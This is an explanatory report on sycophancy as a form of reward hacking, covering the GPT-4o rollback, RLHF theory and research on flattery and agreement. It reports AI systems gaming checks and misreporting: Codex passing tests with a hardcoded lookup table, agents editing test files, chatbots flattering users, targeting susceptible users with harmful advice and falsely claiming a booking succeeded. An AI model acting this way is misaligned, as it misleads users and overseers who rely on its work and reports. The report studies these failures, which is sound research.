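# Sycophancy as reward hacking and the April 2025 GPT-4o rollback

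## Sycophancy, reward hacking and what makes a failure easy to check

Sycophancy is the tendency of a language model to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or sound judgement. It drew wide public attention in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users too much. Many researchers regard sycophancy as a kind of reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the measure used in training without doing what its designers meant the measure to reward.

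*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents, which are language models that write, run and revise programs on their own, by having them build large pieces of software. One task was to build a compiler, which translates a program into instructions a machine can run. The agents could see one set of tests, and the researchers held back another. In one run, the final program from OpenAI's agent Codex did no translating. Codex had run the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table, so its program only had to recognise each test and print the stored answer. The program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

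The conversational case comes from the GPT-4o update. When a user described a plan to sell literal "shit on a stick" as a gag gift, the chatbot called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong*. A user who needed honest advice would not have received it, just as a user who needed a compiler would not have received one. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) calls the result reward hacking because the update's training partly rewarded users' approval.

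The word "sycophant" once covered both failures. In 2021 the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra used it for people who will do anything to make you happy in the short term or to satisfy the letter of your instructions, a description that *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) quotes. Flattery is an example of making you happy in the short term, and the fake compiler is an example of satisfying the letter of your instructions. Later researchers used the word only for flattery and agreement, and mostly dropped the suggestion of a motive. In this report, sycophancy therefore means a pattern in what a model writes, whatever produces it.

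### Why any measure can be gamed

Developers cannot train a model directly on "be helpful" or "write working software", so they use stand-ins they can score. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives the two most relevant here, which are user ratings for helpful conversation and passing unit tests (small checks of a program's output on chosen inputs) for working code.

It is easy to see why tests can fail as a stand-in for correctness, because any set of tests covers a finite number of inputs. If there are perhaps sixty, a lookup table containing the sixty expected outputs will pass every test and do nothing else. Ratings have a similar but less clear-cut weakness. A rating records one person's impression of an answer at one moment, so anything that improves that impression can raise the rating, even if it doesn't improve the answer.

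Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe the general problem in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. They distinguish the true value of a response, *r\**, which nobody can observe in full, from *r̃*, the score that training uses in its place. Because the score combines many qualities into one number, very different responses, such as a valid proof and a convincing fabrication, can receive the same score. Reward hacking occurs when training shifts a model towards responses that raise *r̃* while lowering *r\**. This is a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

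A gap between score and goal does no damage until something searches for high scores. Earlier in the same compiler run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The program managing the run compared candidates by their visible scores alone, so it preferred the table. (Nobody was training Codex at the time. Researchers use "reward hacking" for this kind of selection as well as for training, since the logic is the same.)

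From here on, "test tampering" means reward hacking in code, whether by editing the tests or by hardcoding the expected outputs.

### How a chatbot learns from approval

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. This gives it knowledge and fluency, but does not specifically teach it to answer questions well. Developers train it to do that afterwards, and the classic method has four steps.

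1. **Example answers.** People, or existing models, write good responses to a wide range of prompts, and the developer trains the model to imitate them.
2. **Comparisons.** The model produces two responses to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one. This happens many thousands of times.
3. **A reward model.** The developer trains a second model on those comparisons to predict which response people would prefer. It gives each response a number. In the usual formula, the difference between two numbers sets the predicted odds: equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of one point means that about 73% of people would pick the higher-scoring response, and a lead of two points means about 88%.
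4. **Reinforcement learning.** The chatbot writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A penalty discourages it from drifting too far from where it started.

Steps two to four make up reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The reward model learns which response a person chose but not why, and a person may choose an answer because it is right or because it is pleasant to read. The next section explains how that ambiguity leads to a habit of agreeing and how large the resulting reward gap can be.

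OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training models with a mixture of reward signals, which are scores that make some responses more likely and others less so. These signals cover whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Their relative weights shape the resulting model, and OpenAI concedes that each signal "has its quirks".

### The forms sycophancy takes

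The simplest form of sycophancy is accepting a false claim. A user planning a trip mentions that Nice is the capital of France, and the model plans a visit to the capital without correcting the error.

A model can also abandon a correct answer when the user objects. For example, it works out a sum correctly, the user says the answer looks wrong without giving a reason, and the model apologises and gives a different figure. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours, and the researchers rated this one the most clearly sycophantic.

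A model can inflate its praise without agreeing with the user. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) measures inflated praise as the praise a response contains minus the praise the situation warrants, given the quality of the contribution and the ability expected of the person. Getting a sum right warrants some enthusiasm when a five-year-old does it, but not when an engineer does. In one of the paper's cases, a user presented as a therapist offered a thin moral argument, that "being there seems better than walking away", and Claude Sonnet 4.6 called it "a strong, nuanced answer that most people would not arrive at naturally".

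Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised in 0.3% of its responses on chemistry questions, which have an answer key, and in 41.9% of its responses on moral reasoning, which does not. One would expect this pattern if the lack of an answer key caused overpraise, but the contrast cannot prove that it does, because the two kinds of task also differ in other ways.

The remaining form is endorsing the user's conduct. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) imagine a user who writes, "I think I did something wrong", and a model that answers, "Your actions make sense. You did what is right for you." The model contradicts the user but still tells them what they hoped to hear. Cheng and colleagues call this social sycophancy, meaning unwarranted affirmation of a user's actions, perspective or self-image, even when no factual claim is involved.

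Applying that definition requires judging what is "unwarranted." Someone recently bereaved may need reassurance more than critique, and *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) notes that whether such affirmation is a fault depends on the context. Researchers usually handle this by comparing models with people and checking whether a model affirms where most humans would not.

A model can show one form of sycophancy strongly and another weakly. SycEval, which tested whether models give in to factual rebuttals, ranked Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it covered. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which tested for excessive protection of the user's self-image, ranked Gemini the least sycophantic. A developer could therefore honestly report progress on one form while another did not change.

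### Overt and subtle

Across all of these, sycophancy can be overt or subtle. Overt sycophancy shows in the style of an answer, as in lavish praise like "This is viral gold." Subtle sycophancy lies in what the answer endorses, softens or leaves out, and it can read as balanced advice. An answer might discuss a business plan in three measured paragraphs and never mention its fatal cost problem. Believing that answer would probably be more expensive than believing the overt praise.

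Disagreement can also be sycophantic. The blogger Sean Goedecke argues that the best way to flatter clever people is to offer an objection they can easily refute, which makes them feel like people who welcome rigorous criticism.

Ye and colleagues make a similar but not identical distinction, between explicit and implicit sycophancy. A calm sentence telling someone they were right to deceive a friend is explicit, but its tone would not put a reader on guard. The experts they surveyed recognised some implicit forms less readily. On a scale from −3 to +3, the experts rated unwarranted praise 1.74 on average, well on the sycophantic side. Implicit deference to the user as a person, such as a deferential tone or the omission of hurtful feedback, averaged 0.14, which is close to neutral. However, they rated selective framing in favour of a user's opinion about as sycophantic as open agreement.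 The experts were reading one-line descriptions of each behaviour, whereas a user sees only the answer and isn't told what it omits.

### What makes a failure easy to check

Legibility is how easily someone other than the model can establish that a response is bad, given their time, knowledge and records. It depends on whether an independent check exists, whether the affected person can run it, whether evidence remains, and whether that person wants the failure found.

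Code usually has an independent check. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) used hidden tests, alerts for any change to the test files, and other language models as judges to catch cheating agents. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered tests to contradict the instructions, for example by requiring a program to deny that 7 is prime, so any program that passed must have cheated. None of these checks is foolproof. In three *EvilGenie* cases, Claude Code passed both the visible and hidden tests with a shortcut that did not solve the general problem.

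There are no hidden tests for advice about a quarrel with a sister, and the closest substitute is the judgment of a crowd. Cheng and colleagues collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the 11 models they tested said the writer was not in the wrong in 51% of cases. This is good evidence that models side with users too often, but much weaker evidence that any single answer is wrong, because readers can misjudge a quarrel and a particular writer may have been right.

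The person affected by a failure cannot always check for it. A developer with a fake compiler finds out by running it on a new program, and the traveller bound for Nice could look up the capital in seconds. But someone asking about a quarrel would need the other party's account, which the model has not heard either. People also often ask for advice because they lack the expertise to judge the matter themselves.

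Both code and chat logs preserve evidence of these failures, but the evidence in chat logs is less complete. Anyone who reads the code can see the 2,900-line table. A chat log records excessive praise and any right answer that the model replaced with a wrong one, but it lacks any warning the model didn't give and any facts about the quarrel that the user left out.

The last question separates the cases most sharply, because a developer wants to know that a compiler is fake, while a flattered user may not want to know that a response is flattery. Users who enjoy sycophantic responses make few complaints about them. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, Cheng and colleagues found that people rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality than responses that did not take their side, and were more willing to use the model again.

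By these standards, the business-plan answer was easier to check than most sycophancy. The idea was so absurd and the praise so effusive that a stranger with no expertise could see the problem from a screenshot. Georgetown Law reports a warning from AI experts that later sycophancy may be more skilful and harder to detect.

How easy a failure is to check has little to do with how much harm it does. In late 2025 OpenAI noticed that its models had started to mention goblins. A single mention is harmless, but the habit was easy to measure because anyone can count the word, and its use had risen by 175% after one model launch. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward signal for a "Nerdy" personality, which tended to score answers containing goblins or gremlins above similar answers without them. OpenAI has since removed the signal.

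So developers corrected a nearly harmless fault once people could count it, though the correction took months. Quiet approval of a bad decision can do far more damage, and it leaves no such word to search for. It is unclear whether correction depends on how harmful a failure is or on how visible it is. If it depends on harm, we would expect developers to remove quiet approval at least as reliably as gushing praise. If it depends on visibility, they will remove only the praise.

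## How training on approval teaches a model to agree

Training on approval can teach a model to agree only if agreement tends to win approval. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for that tendency in 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, a public data set in which crowdworkers had marked the more helpful answer in each pair. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. Using only those features, a statistical model correctly predicted the crowdworkers' choices for 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as good as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

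Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors that an answer would win, though not always the best. Truthfulness also helped. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6%.

Another of their experiments put truth and agreement in direct competition. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and scored answers to them with the reward model used to train Claude 2. A persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception beat a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually won, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still won 45% of the time. (The endorsements were unusually good ones, each the best of 4,096 attempts, so these figures show what a reward model can fall for, not how often it does so in everyday use.)

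Crowdworkers who compared the same kinds of answers usually preferred the correction with an explanation, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were not the users in the conversations, so the agreement did not flatter them, and they had no internet access. They probably sometimes chose the answer that endorsed the misconception because they could not tell it was wrong. If so, part of the reward for agreement comes from people who are trying to reward the truth.

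It is less clear how much of the preference for agreement is a fault, because a model should agree with a user who is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore graded the validity of each user's claim before checking whether people preferred the more agreeable answer. In hh-rlhf, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, with the rest tied, a lead of 10.6 points for agreement. The lead was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two models' answers, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collects choices from people in five countries.

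Agreement's lead was often largest where agreement was appropriate. In hh-rlhf, it was 14.5 points for valid factual claims and 3.4 points for invalid moral or interpersonal ones. This weakens the simple explanation that raters like flattery and models learn to supply it. But a reward model trained on many cases where raters were right to prefer agreement may still learn to score agreement itself highly, including when the user is wrong.

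### From raters' choices to a reward gap

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out mathematically when a bias in raters' choices changes a model's behaviour. They consider prompts in which the user states or implies a false belief, and sort the possible answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it. The reward gap is the average reward for agreeing minus the average reward for correcting, so a positive gap means that the reward model scores agreeing answers higher on average.

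The usual formula linking rewards to raters' choices is called the Bradley–Terry model. If answers a and b have rewards r(a) and r(b), the predicted share of raters who prefer a is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

Run backwards, the same formula turns a share of raters into a difference in reward:

r(a) − r(b) = ln(P / (1 − P))

Shapira and colleagues define a bias statistic, B, using only mixed pairs, which have one agreeing answer and one correcting answer. Comparing two answers of the same kind doesn't show whether raters prefer agreement to correction. For each mixed pair, they use the second formula to convert the share of raters who prefer the agreeing answer. B is the average of the results, weighted by how often the base model (the model before this stage of training) would produce each pair. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters exactly and data is unlimited, B equals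 the reward gap.

Real raters won't fit the formula exactly, so a positive B doesn't guarantee a positive gap. Shapira and colleagues prove that the gap is still positive if B is large enough compared with the error. If ε is the average error in the predicted shares on mixed pairs, and all the shares lie between δ and 1 − δ, then the gap is at least B − ε/(δ(1 − δ)). For example, with an average error of two percentage points and shares between 10% and 90%, the gap is positive for any B above about 0.22.

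The gap can be negative even when most raters prefer agreement. Suppose ten agreeing answers are each compared with the same correction. Nine are pleasant and plausible, and 60% of raters prefer each one to the correction. The tenth is absurd, and only 1% prefer it. Each of the nine adds about 0.41 to the total and the tenth subtracts about 4.6, so agreement earns slightly less reward on average than the correction. The theorem is not about style, but this suggests that sycophancy which raters find ridiculous tends to lower the reward for agreement, while sycophancy that reads well keeps it up.

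Raters may lean towards agreement because a supportive answer seems kinder, even if they don't share the user's belief. Or they may hold the same misconception as the user and prefer the answer that confirms it. If shared misconceptions matter much, the lean should be strongest when people judge answers to their own prompts, because the rater and the user then have the same beliefs. Shapira and colleagues offer this as a conjecture and do not test it.

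The figures from Bhattacharjee and colleagues fit the conjecture loosely. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the more agreeable answer led by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where real users vote. It led by 3.4 points in hh-rlhf, where crowdworkers chose as if they had written the requests, and trailed by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. However, the three data sets also differ in prompts, instructions and participants, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of judging answers to one's own question.

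### From a reward gap to a habit

A reward gap changes nothing until training acts on it. In the usual formulation, reinforcement learning looks for the model π that maximises

average reward − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the base model, and the KL divergence measures how far the new model's distribution of answers has moved from the old one. The number β sets how hard training pushes. A large β makes movement cheap, so the model can go further in pursuit of reward. (Many papers, including the survey by Wang and colleagues, put β in front of the penalty instead, so that a large β means a cautious update.)

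This problem has an exact solution. For a prompt x and an answer y,

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

The trained model's probability for each answer is the base model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward, then divided by Z so that the probabilities add up to one. In this idealised form, training only reweights answers that the base model could already produce.

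The covariance theorem of Shapira and colleagues follows directly. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the false belief and 0 if it corrects it. The change in the rate of agreement is then

Cov(A, exp(βr)) / Z

with the covariance taken over the base model's answers. Agreement rises exactly when the answers that agree tend to be the ones with the larger exponential weights. Since A has only two values, one can also write the change as p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z, where p is the base model's rate of agreement, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers. The factor p(1 − p) is important. A base model that almost never agrees with a certain falsehood gives training almost nothing to amplify.

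When β is small, the change has the same sign as the reward gap. When β is large, a few very high-scoring answers can dominate the averages and reverse the direction of the change. Suppose that every agreeing answer scores 1, while 95% of correcting answers score 0 and the other 5% score 3. Agreeing answers have a much higher average score, and training at β = 1 increases agreement. At β = 2, the high-scoring corrections carry so much weight that training reduces agreement.

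An illustrative example shows how sensitive the result can be. The numbers are invented and do not describe any real model. A base model agrees with some false belief 30% of the time. Its developer combines two reward signals. One of them scores corrections 0.4 higher than agreement. The other predicts whether users will give a thumbs-up, the kind of signal that OpenAI used in the April 2025 update, and scores agreement 0.6 higher than correction. If the thumbs-up signal has weight w and the other has weight 1 − w, the reward gap is

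0.6w − 0.4(1 − w) = w − 0.4

For simplicity, all agreeing answers score the same, and so do all correcting ones. With w = 0.5, agreeing answers score 0.1 higher. At β = 10, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(10 × 0.1), or about 2.72. Agreeing and correcting answers then have relative weights of 0.3 × 2.72 = 0.82 and 0.7, so the rate of agreement is 0.82/1.52, or 54%. The same calculation for other values of w gives the following rates.

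| Weight w on thumbs-up | Reward gap | Agreement at β = 1 | Agreement at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.1 | 28% | 14% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.5 | +0.1 | 32% | 54% |
| 0.6 | +0.2 | 34% | 76% |

Raising w from 0.3 to 0.5, with both signals and the raters' preferences unchanged, takes the model from correcting the belief six times out of seven to endorsing it more often than not. A gap of 0.1 is also small, since under the Bradley–Terry formula it corresponds to about 52.5% of raters preferring one answer to another. The weight w determines the direction in which the model moves, and β determines how far it moves.

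Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by generating N answers to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. A similar theorem applies to this method, called best-of-N selection. If U is the share of the base model's answers that score no higher than a given answer, agreement changes by N × Cov(A, U^(N−1)). The change depends on how the answers rank, not on how far apart their scores are. In the example with w = 0.5, every agreeing answer narrowly outscores every correcting one, so the best of four answers agrees unless all four are corrections. That raises agreement from 30% to 76%. With w = 0.3, the best of four agrees only if all four do, which happens less than 1% of the time.

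### Testing the prediction

The theorems don't establish whether actual reward models have positive gaps. To test this, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' benchmark and added pressure from the user. In some prompts, the user suggested a wrong answer but admitted being unsure. In others, the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers with instructions to support the user's stance and 64 with instructions to put factual accuracy first. Three public reward models, with roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored all 128 answers.

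The gap was positive on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and slightly more often when the user challenged an earlier answer. The largest reward model did not do noticeably better than the smallest.

The researchers then divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N selection to a separate model's answers. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts with a positive gap and less sycophantic on prompts with a negative gap. Both results match the theory. The model was also more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before it.

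These results are better evidence that the mechanism exists than of how large its effect is. The agreeing and correcting answers came from different instructions, so they may differ in tone as well as content, and a reward model could score the more encouraging tone higher. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this but did not control for it. The reward models were also small and public, whereas companies often use much larger private ones.

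On the other 60–70% of prompts, the reward model scored the correction higher, so more optimisation should make a model more honest there. That may be why Sharma and colleagues found mixed effects when they optimised against Claude 2's reward model. Best-of-N selection reduced two of the three forms of sycophancy they measured, while reinforcement learning increased some forms, including the tendency to repeat a user's mistakes. A model's average score could therefore improve while the model got worse on the questions where raters find agreement most convincing.

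### What was there before the ratings

In the tilted formula, the reward scales the probability that the model gave each response before reinforcement learning. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, and they concluded that earlier training stages had probably contributed to the sycophancy.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) go further in *Don't Blame The Preferences* and argue that most of the sycophancy comes from the earlier stages of training. They tested three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers have published a copy from each stage. On the social sycophancy benchmark ELEPHANT, the models scored between 41% and 53% after pretraining, and between 75% and 84% after the next stage, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The later training on preferences added little. Across three benchmarks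 and three models, it increased sycophancy in four cases out of nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

This is good evidence that raters' preferences are not the only cause of sycophancy, or even the main cause in these models. It is weaker evidence that training on approval played no part. Much of the example data came from leading commercial models that had gone through preference training. That training could have made them more likely to agree, and the open models could then have learned to agree by imitating their examples. Yang and colleagues say they cannot rule this out.

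Researchers also disagree about one of the three models, OLMo 3. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that its sycophantic agreement more than doubled during preference training, whereas Yang and colleagues found increases of about two to four points. The two studies used different tests, which can greatly affect the results. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that such conflicts arise partly from how sycophancy is measured. A common test counts how often a model changes its answer after a user objects, but this can happen either because the objection strongly affects the model or because the model never held the answer firmly. The later stages of training mostly change how firmly the model holds its answers.

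The preference data behind the increase in OLMo 3 didn't consist of people's votes, either. In the part that had the strongest effect, one model wrote the preferred answers and another wrote the rejected ones. The more sycophantic the first model was relative to the second, the more sycophantic OLMo became. A model can evidently pick up a habit of agreeing from another model without any person approving of it. So whichever measurement one trusts, one can't determine from these open models how much a company's chatbot learns from its users' approval.

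### A penalty for agreement

If the reward gap causes the drift, a developer could try to cancel it. Shapira and colleagues ask for the model that stays as close as possible to the result of ordinary training, subject to one condition: it must not agree with false beliefs more often than the base model did. They prove that exactly one model meets this description, and that a developer can reach it by subtracting a fixed amount, λ, from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. For a single prompt,

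λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀)

or zero if that is negative. In the illustrative example with w = 0.5, λ comes to 0.1, the same as the reward gap, and agreement returns to 30%. Since it would be impractical to compute a separate λ for each prompt, they also derive a version with one λ for all of them.

In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a simple sycophancy detector on a reward model's internal activations and subtracted the detector's score from the reward. This reduced sycophancy in several open models.

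The penalty only prevents an increase, though. A model that already agrees 30% of the time when this stage begins will still agree 30% of the time after training with the penalty. If Yang and colleagues are right that most sycophancy develops before this stage, a penalty of this size would leave most of it in place.

It also depends on a detector that can recognise agreement with a false belief. That requires knowing what the user believes, whether the belief is false, and whether the answer endorses it. Users often imply a belief without stating it, and an answer can endorse one through the facts it includes or omits. Shapira and colleagues point out that soft endorsement is hard to distinguish from neutrality, and that training against an imperfect detector risks teaching the model to exploit the detector's mistakes.

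Extending the illustrative example shows the danger. Suppose that half of the agreeing answers are overt and half are subtle, each making up 15% of the base model's answers, and that the detector catches only the overt ones. Without any penalty, training with w = 0.5 and β = 10 would raise each kind to about 27%. With the penalty, overt agreement would fall to about 12%, but subtle agreement would rise to about 32%, more than if the developer had done nothing. Total agreement would fall from 54% to 44%, and a developer relying on the detector would conclude that the problem had been solved.

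### Training on users' own reactions

Hired raters often judge answers to other people's questions, but when a developer trains on hearts and thumbs-up from the public, the person who asked the question always rates the answer. Shapira and colleagues suspect that this arrangement produces the most sycophancy.

Meta tried training its Meta AI chatbot on user approval. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that predicts whether a user will respond to a message with a heart, which Meta calls a "love" reaction. Only about one message in a thousand receives one. Meta chose this signal partly because users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week.

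The researchers trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness, as judged by expert annotators, and 0.3 on safety. The weight on love was 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in the moderate version and 0.3 in the aggressive version. The researchers then ran an A/B test with at least a million prompts for each version. The moderate version received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline. The aggressive version received 28% more, an increase from about 1,000 hearts per million messages to about 1,280.

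Helpfulness scores fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. Most visibly, answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

The aggressive version also said goodbye unusually often. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The share of messages with "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the model said goodbye at every turn, even though the user was still typing. Han and colleagues call this reward hacking and treat it as a limit on how heavily training can weight the love signal.

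Han and colleagues did not measure whether the model agreed more with false beliefs, so the study is not direct evidence of sycophancy that reduces accuracy. But its results suggest that the love signal would do little to prevent it. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual answers, and it sometimes marked down justified refusals, because users seldom send a heart after a refusal. Han and colleagues found the change in tone by reading examples and running a sentiment classifier, and they concede that this approach can miss subtler changes. For example, someone reading transcripts will notice if a chatbot keeps saying goodbye, but could easily miss it becoming a little less willing to mention the flaw in a plan.

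Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already explored how much worse the results could be. Since running such an experiment on the public would be unethical, they used language models to play the users and give the thumbs-up and thumbs-down. The chatbot was usually a small, safety-trained Llama model that at first behaved well in nearly all the scenarios. Within a few rounds of training on the simulated feedback, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit theft, and agreed with political views however extreme.

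In those runs every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic, so the researchers repeated the therapy scenario with a population in which only 2% of users rewarded it and the other 98% rewarded sound advice. The chatbot learned to use the background information about each user to tell the two groups apart. It gave harmful encouragement to the 2% and appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. This happened even when the background information didn't describe the 2% as gullible, as long as something distinguished them.

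The Bradley–Terry account can't explain this result because it treats raters as one population with one average bias. Averaged over all users, the chatbot would have appeared to give good advice. Existing sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks also missed the problem. Even when every user was susceptible, the trained models often scored no worse than before, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, there was no difference.

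The users were simulated with a small Llama model, a crude stand-in for a person in distress, so the study doesn't measure how often real feedback would produce such targeting. It does show that a model can learn through ordinary training to target a small group of users who reward bad advice, without anyone intending it.

Attempts to prevent the damage had uneven results. Mixing standard safety data into the training improved the models' benchmark scores but did little to change how they treated susceptible users. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some scenarios. In another scenario, the chatbot had to book a trip with a tool that always failed, and ordinary feedback training had taught it to claim that the booking had succeeded. With the filter in place, it stopped lying but learned to discourage people from travelling,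 for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is harder for users to notice than a false booking, which they would discover at the airport, because people who decide to stay at home never learn that the booking failed.

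## Where the comparison with tampering with tests holds and where it fails

The travel chatbot was rewarded for satisfying users, both when it made false bookings and when it later tried to put people off travelling. Researchers who group sycophancy with test tampering have in mind this kind of switch from one way of earning a reward to another. Wang and colleagues treat flattery, padded answers, invented reasoning and interference with an evaluator as different ways of exploiting the same gap between a model's training score and the true value of its output.

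Both behaviours can also grow as training optimises more strongly for a high score. Sycophancy did so on prompts with a positive reward gap in best-of-N tests by Shapira and colleagues. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two open models on coding tasks and rewarded any solution that passed the unit tests. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that both models learned to edit the test files.

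Sycophancy and tampering with tests both spread when they are rewarded, but neither has to grow. Sycophancy shrank where the reward gap was negative. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 (a system card is a developer's account of how it tested a model) reports that the rate of successful cheating stayed roughly stable throughout reinforcement learning.

Sycophancy and tampering with tests act on different things. Wang and colleagues place sycophancy at the level of surface features, because the model supplies something the evaluator already likes and leaves the evaluator unchanged. They place rewriting tests at the level of the environment, because the model changes the evaluator itself. Hardcoding, the trick behind the fake compiler, also leaves the tests unchanged and supplies the outputs they require. Flattery is therefore more like hardcoding than like editing a test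 file. An alert for changed files will catch an edited test but not flattery, which changes no files.

### A faithful measure of what raters prefer

Shapira and colleagues make the best argument against the comparison. When the reward comes from unit tests or a proof checker, they write, bad behaviour is rewarded only if someone specified the check badly. A reward model is only meant to predict what people prefer, so if they prefer agreement and it scores agreement highly, its prediction is correct. They conclude that sycophancy is "a feature of the preference distribution" and that the reward modelling has not failed.

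On this view, sycophancy is not reward hacking, because the raters wanted agreeable answers and got them. The developer who wanted a compiler, by contrast, got only a table of stored answers.

The reply is that developers never wanted ratings for their own sake, only as a stand-in for whether an answer served the user. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, separate three quantities that are easy to run together:

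- the true quality of an answer, which experts without a time limit might establish
- the rating that one person gives it, usually in a hurry
- the training score, which imitates such ratings

Shapira and colleagues' argument is about how well the score matches the ratings. Even when the two match perfectly, the ratings can be a poor guide to quality, and exploiting the difference between ratings and quality is still reward hacking.

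For advice, the true target is something like the user's considered interest, meaning what the user would want from the answer after learning the relevant facts and thinking it over. Someone who believes that Nice is the capital of France would not, on reflection, want a chatbot to agree. Likewise, a crowdworker who chose the wrong answer out of ignorance would not stand by that choice after learning the facts, and a reward model that accurately learns such choices reproduces the mistake.

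Unit tests are accurate in the same narrow sense. The tests that the fake compiler passed correctly measured whether it returned the right outputs for those inputs, but not whether it was a working compiler. Tests and ratings can both be accurate and still be open to exploitation.

The reply works less well where a preference for comfort survives reflection. Suppose someone shows a chatbot a poem they wrote for fun, knowing that they want encouragement, and would still want it tomorrow. A warm answer gives them what they want, and calling it reward hacking requires somebody else to decide what they ought to want. Such cases are rare in coding, because a person who asks for a compiler would not decide on reflection that they wanted a lookup table. The reply also has trouble with quarrels, because the user's considered interest may leave out the interests of the sister on the other side. Even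 a perfect measure of the user's interest could therefore reward an answer that treats her unfairly.

The comparison therefore fits agreement with false beliefs well, and it fits praise and reassurance less well.

The objection also affects how developers can fix the problem. A developer who finds a lookup table can add tests, and each new test brings the measure closer to the goal. But more ratings of the same kind would only make the reward model better at predicting the preference that caused the sycophancy. A developer would have to change the feedback, for example by giving raters more time and better information. Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as supporting feedback from written rules or other models. But Wang and colleagues warn that a model used as a judge passes on its own blind spots, and the training of OLMo 3 showed that a model can learn to agree with users from another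 model, without any human votes.

A blanket ban also has much smaller drawbacks for test tampering than for sycophancy. A developer can forbid a model to edit the test files and lose little, except when a test is wrong. Forbidding agreement would produce a model that contradicts users who are right.

### The same four questions for both

The two failures differ further in legibility. The table puts the four questions to a typical case of each.

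| Question | Test tampering | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an independent check? | Usually, such as hidden tests or a record of changed files | For factual claims, yes. For personal advice, only other people's judgement |
| Can the affected person run it? | Usually, by trying the program on new inputs | Often not, because people ask about things they cannot judge |
| Does evidence remain? | Yes, in the code | In part. Chat logs keep the praise but lack the omitted warning |
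| Does that person want the failure found? | Nearly always | Not always, because the failure may be pleasant |

The last row affects the others. People who want to find a failure will put resources into a better check, as developers of coding models have done.

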